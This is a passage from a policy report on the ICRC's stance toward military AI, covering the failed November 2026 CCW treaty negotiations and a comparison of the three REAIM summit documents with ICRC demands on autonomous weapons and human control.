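In the working paper, the ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons that target people might spread beyond the battlefield. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons.

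Even so, the ICRC urged states to begin negotiations on the existing draft, though it wrote that any future treaty would need its additions. This was a sensible tactic in a forum where one objection can block a decision, but it meant that negotiations could open without agreement on the ban the ICRC cared about most.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The ICRC had chosen the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, as the place to launch negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans that had already been proposed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15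 in 2028.

Support was broad. On 29 October, 163 states had voted for a new General Assembly resolution. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of a binding treaty at 98.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final hours. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him. On Friday afternoon the text still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about 2 a.m. on Saturday it called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3.30 a.m. the text contained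 neither.

The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. This instrument might carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view.

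Russia's role is well supported, since the Guardian and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attribute the failure to its objections. The American role is less clear. Before the conference, the Guardian reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding treaty, and Løvold describes both the United States and Russia weakening the text during the week. But the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russia's.

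In a statement dated 20 November and updated the next day, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and renewed its call for binding rules. On 24 November, the ICRC president spoke to the Security Council about human control. The new mandate still allows states to produce a binding protocol by 2028, but only if every party, including Russia, agrees. States could also end the process with another non-binding document.

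## How does the ICRC regard the non-binding documents the summits produced?

The ICRC seems to accept voluntary texts as a way to put existing law into practice, but not as a substitute for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It has no known published assessment of any of the three summit documents. Its only known assessments of REAIM date from 2023 and concern the Hague summit as an event. Indirect evidence of its view comes from its reaction to a similar text and its requests to states elsewhere.

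### What states endorsed

The REAIM Call to Action, from The Hague, has 25 points for governments, companies, researchers and international organisations. It calls for military AI that fully accords with "international legal obligations", but does not mention IHL, legal reviews or autonomous weapons. Its supporters promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and stress human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacities. Much of the rest concerns research, training and the exchange of good practice.

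The REAIM Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 Seoul summit, is more specific. Its endorsers affirm that AI applications must comply with international law, including IHL, and encourage "effective legal review procedures". They call for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The text does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that treaty campaigners use, although the Spanish Foreign Ministry later credited the Blueprint with it. The Blueprint lists AI-enabled weapons among the uses that deserve particular attention and acknowledges the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. It contains no ban and no call for a treaty.

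REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), from A Coruña, turns more of this into tasks. States should conduct legal reviews, tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails and consider risk assessments before deployment. Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Sixteen months earlier, the ICRC had said that such systems must "support, rather than hinder or replace, human decision-making", in a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee titled *Let us remember that disarmament saves lives, curbs arms race* (Gisel, 2024). The similar wording does not prove that the drafters borrowed from the ICRC. On autonomous weapons, Pathways only notes the CCW's work.

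Pathways is weaker than the Blueprint on nuclear weapons. In Seoul, states had stressed the need for human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, but Pathways has no such sentence. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out that Pathways also omits a proposal by the Global Commission on REAIM for a binding agreement on such control. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states would not accept conditions on their arsenals. That explains the missing treaty proposal better than the missing sentence, because the United States, a nuclear-armed state, had endorsed the Blueprint with that sentence in it.

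Support for the documents has fallen:

- **The Hague:** RSIS gives more than 50 endorsing states. The Reuters reporter Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, gives around 60. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action.
- **Seoul:** The South Korean Foreign Ministry (2024) counted 61 states. The United States endorsed the Blueprint and China did not.
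- **A Coruña:** Only 35 of 85 participating countries supported Pathways at the close, according to Orlonskaya, in *World Powers Failed to Agree on Control Over Military AI*. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

RSIS attributes part of the decline to the summit's delay from 2025, which made it lose momentum, and part to worsening US relations with China and Europe.

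### How close the documents come to the ICRC's demands

| ICRC demand | Call to Action | Blueprint | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use military AI only in line with IHL | Partly met: international law in general | Met | Met |
| Preserve human judgement in decisions that endanger people | Partly met: human oversight | Partly met: "appropriate" involvement | Partly met: tools should not replace judgement |
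| Review the legality of AI weapons and of decision-support systems that affect their use | Omitted | Encouraged | Recommended for weapons, means and methods |
| Keep decision-support tools out of nuclear command and control | Omitted | Partly met: humans keep control | Omitted |
| Ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons | Omitted | Omitted, but acknowledges CCW talks | Omitted, but notes CCW talks |

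"Met" here refers only to the documents' wording. All three are voluntary, so a state that ignored them would break the law only where they repeat a rule that already binds it.

The documents partly match the ICRC's position on human judgement, but they leave armies wide discretion. An officer might have to approve 600 proposed targets in one shift. Under Pathways, human involvement should be "appropriate" to the operational context, the risks and benefits, and the person's training and fatigue, among other factors. A commander could argue that an urgent operation makes one minute per target appropriate. The ICRC would still want the officer to check the tool's output against other information. The Call to Action, the vaguest of the three documents, is the only one that mentions limits on people's time.

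The Blueprint also says that personnel should be able to adequately "understand, explain, trace and trust" the outputs of AI systems. The ICRC worries that people will trust these outputs too much, a tendency called automation bias. "Adequately" may mean that users should trust only outputs that deserve it, but the Blueprint does not mention automation bias.

The recommendation on legal reviews in Pathways covers AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods of warfare". Whether it satisfies the ICRC or falls well short depends on how states interpret "methods". The ICRC reads the word to include decision-support systems that influence how forces use their weapons. A state that reads it more narrowly could review its weapons but not the program that picks their targets, and still say that it had followed Pathways.

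The summit documents differ most from the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons. A state could endorse all three documents and still deploy a munition that seeks out and attacks people carrying rifles, as long as the state considered that use lawful. The ICRC wants to ban such weapons regardless of how well they work.

The documents also differ from the ICRC in their attitude to adopting AI. In the Call to Action, states recognise that adopting AI too late may disadvantage an armed force and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. In the Blueprint, they stress that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation. Gisel urged governments and armed forces to take a "precautionary approach". In its 2025 recommendations, the ICRC asks them to decide whether to use a tool at all before deciding how, but none of the summit documents puts that question first.

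Pathways does well on accountability, which is also a theme of the ICRC's own recommendations. It recommends digital forensics, incident reporting, after-action reviews and clear chains of command for operations that involve AI, and encourages each government to appoint a responsible official. These measures would help investigators find out who approved an unlawful strike and what the system had shown that person.

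### What the ICRC said about the Hague summit

Three weeks after the first summit, the ICRC addressed the CCW's expert group in Geneva. Its address, *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), lists the summit among several initiatives that showed growing international attention to concerns about autonomous weapons. The others were a joint statement by 70 states at the General Assembly and a conference that Luxembourg was about to hold.

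The ICRC spoke most warmly of a different meeting, welcoming "in particular" a communiqué that Latin American and Caribbean states had just adopted in Costa Rica. The communiqué acknowledged the need for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. In May, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) again mentioned the communiqué first, then cited the Hague summit as a sign of appetite for political action.

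In both statements the ICRC argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject that the Call to Action does not mention. It therefore used the fact that governments had met, rather than what they had endorsed, to support its case. The statements show that the ICRC saw the summit as politically useful, but not whether it thought the Call to Action was a good document.

### Its verdict on a comparable text

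The May statement also contains a detailed judgement of another non-binding text, the conclusions that the CCW's expert group had just reached. Their central prohibition ruled out the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL. The ICRC gave four objections:

- The wording does not address the ethical concerns about autonomous weapons, especially those that target people.
- It arguably does not cover a weapon that is unlawful in some circumstances and lawful in others.
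- It applies only to use, so it would not stop anyone from developing a weapon that is unlawful by design.
- It does not indicate which types of weapon could never comply.

The ICRC concluded that the prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", but it thought the text's structure could form the basis for new rules. It called the group's limits on targets, duration, area and scale of use important, but complained that they were too general to constrain anyone.

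The ICRC has not applied this test to the REAIM documents, but much of its criticism of the CCW text would also apply to them. The Blueprint's statement that forces must apply AI "in accordance with applicable national and international law" gives a weapons designer no more guidance than the CCW group's prohibition did, and an army that already thinks its weapon is lawful would not have to change anything. By the same reasoning, the ICRC would probably prefer the parts of Pathways that set out specific steps for armies, such as testing a system for a defined use and keeping records of its errors.

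REAIM compares well with the CCW group in one respect. The group's chair had proposed that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Most delegations agreed, but the group left the requirement out of its conclusions, which the ICRC regretted. Sixteen months later, the Blueprint's endorsers accepted that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. They could agree to this partly because the text was not binding and a state that disliked it could stay out without blocking the others.

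### Where the ICRC accepts voluntary measures

The ICRC does not object to non-binding texts in general. In an October 2025 paper, it called on all states that had not yet done so to endorse the 2022 Political Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which then had 88 endorsers. Like the REAIM documents, that declaration is voluntary, but its endorsers commit to restrict or refrain from using such weapons in towns when they can expect civilian harm. In the same paper, the ICRC discussed military AI without naming REAIM or asking anyone to endorse its documents.

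The REAIM documents include no comparable limit on a particular way of fighting, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the ICRC and the rest of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement had campaigned on explosive weapons in cities for over a decade.

In its April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC insisted on new binding rules only for autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, it made recommendations and accepted that guidance or policy measures might be enough. For AI in cyber operations, it asked states to consider whether existing law provides sufficient safeguards or whether additional limits are needed.

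It also asked states to include those binding rules in wider discussions of military AI, to avoid a gap between the two subjects. This request applies to REAIM, whose documents deal with military AI in general and mostly leave autonomous weapons to the CCW. The ICRC has a practical reason to resist this separation, because a program that recommends targets to an officer can become part of an autonomous weapon if an army connects it to a munition and removes the officer.

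### Silence after Seoul

The ICRC had several opportunities to comment on the Blueprint. One came the day after the Seoul summit, when its regional head spoke at a defence forum in the same city. The speech, *Upholding humanitarian principles amid security crises in an interconnected world* (Staehelin, 2024), mentioned neither AI nor REAIM. This is weak evidence of the ICRC's view of the Blueprint, because the panel was about security crises in general and the speech was about respect for IHL and access for aid workers.

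Gisel's speech five weeks later is better evidence of the ICRC's view. It covered both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, and Gisel praised other recent political texts by name, including the declaration on explosive weapons and the UN's Pact for the Future, but not the Blueprint. Gisel may have left it out because only some UN members had endorsed it, or because the ICRC did not think it important enough.

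Pathways did not change what the ICRC wanted on autonomous weapons. Four months after A Coruña, the ICRC was still asking states to start negotiating a protocol. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly had opened that month's UN talks on military AI to the ICRC, which may have discussed Pathways there.

### Laws or guidelines?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, has been much blunter. Its campaigners went to A Coruña to ask for laws instead of guidelines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that unenforceable guidelines are not enough when AI tools are already causing harm in Gaza and Ukraine, and noted that neither earlier summit had recommended new legal safeguards. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), the coalition had also objected that companies selling military AI exhibit at the summits, which it thinks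 gives too much weight to people who profit from the technology's spread. It warned states not to let such initiatives distract them from negotiating a treaty.

The ICRC agrees with the coalition that a treaty on autonomous weapons is needed. The coalition also wants legal rules on other military AI, including tools that reduce a person to a data point for killing, while the ICRC has left open whether decision-support systems need new law. Unlike the coalition, the ICRC has not publicly attacked REAIM. Its delegates took part in the first two summits, and it depends on access to the governments and armed forces that attend them.

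Defenders of voluntary norms reply that such norms can keep up with the technology. The Blueprint's endorsers called for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" for that reason. States have produced three REAIM documents in three years, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a protocol. But these documents help civilians only if armies act on them, and none of the three includes a way to check whether armies do.

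A second argument is that REAIM brings together technical, industrial, operational and legal expertise, which states call its "distinct added value" in Pathways. Engineers can explain why a model fails on unfamiliar images, and officers can explain what a tired crew will do with its output. Companies would also have to carry out many of the ICRC's own recommendations, such as providing screens that let users challenge a result. This is a good reason to include companies in the summit, but a weaker reason to keep the resulting text voluntary, because governments can consult companies and then write binding rules.

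Voluntary norms may also become law later. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared the Blueprint with the principles of NATO, the United States and others, and found substantial overlap. Liivoja argued that such principles can help states interpret or develop existing law, and noted that the CCW group was considering some of them for a possible instrument. But the Blueprint calls for "human-centric" AI without explaining the term, as Liivoja observed, so its endorsers need not mean what the ICRC means by a human-centred approach.

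The record of 2026 gives little sign that endorsing a guideline makes a state less likely to support a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed Pathways and also sponsored the plan for 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. The United States opposed a timetable for a binding treaty and did not endorse Pathways either. These positions weaken both the fear that guidelines give governments an easy excuse to avoid a treaty and the claim that a voluntary text will bring in the major military powers. The lists of endorsers cannot show whether the summits took up time and attention that diplomats would otherwise have spent on a treaty.

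### From REAIM to the United Nations

The strongest practical argument for REAIM is that its founders took the subject to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. RSIS describes this as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. The ICRC's 2025 submission responded to this resolution.

The ICRC welcomed the resolution's support for compliance with IHL and for a human-centric approach. It later called the resolution and the Secretary-General's report "important steps forward". These are its most favourable known comments on anything REAIM's founders have produced, although it did not mention their role. In October 2025 it urged states to hold structured discussions on military AI in the General Assembly and "other relevant fora", which could include REAIM, although the ICRC named only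 the General Assembly.

The same two countries sponsored a second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and its implications for peace and security. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend. Most participants thought further talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states work on next steps for the General Assembly to discuss that autumn.

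Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, call the UN process more formal than REAIM and, for states, more inclusive. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the talks could grow into a single forum on military AI, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. Such a forum would let the ICRC raise autonomous weapons and decision-support systems together, as it asked in 2025. It would also include Russia, which the organisers of the first two REAIM summits did not invite.
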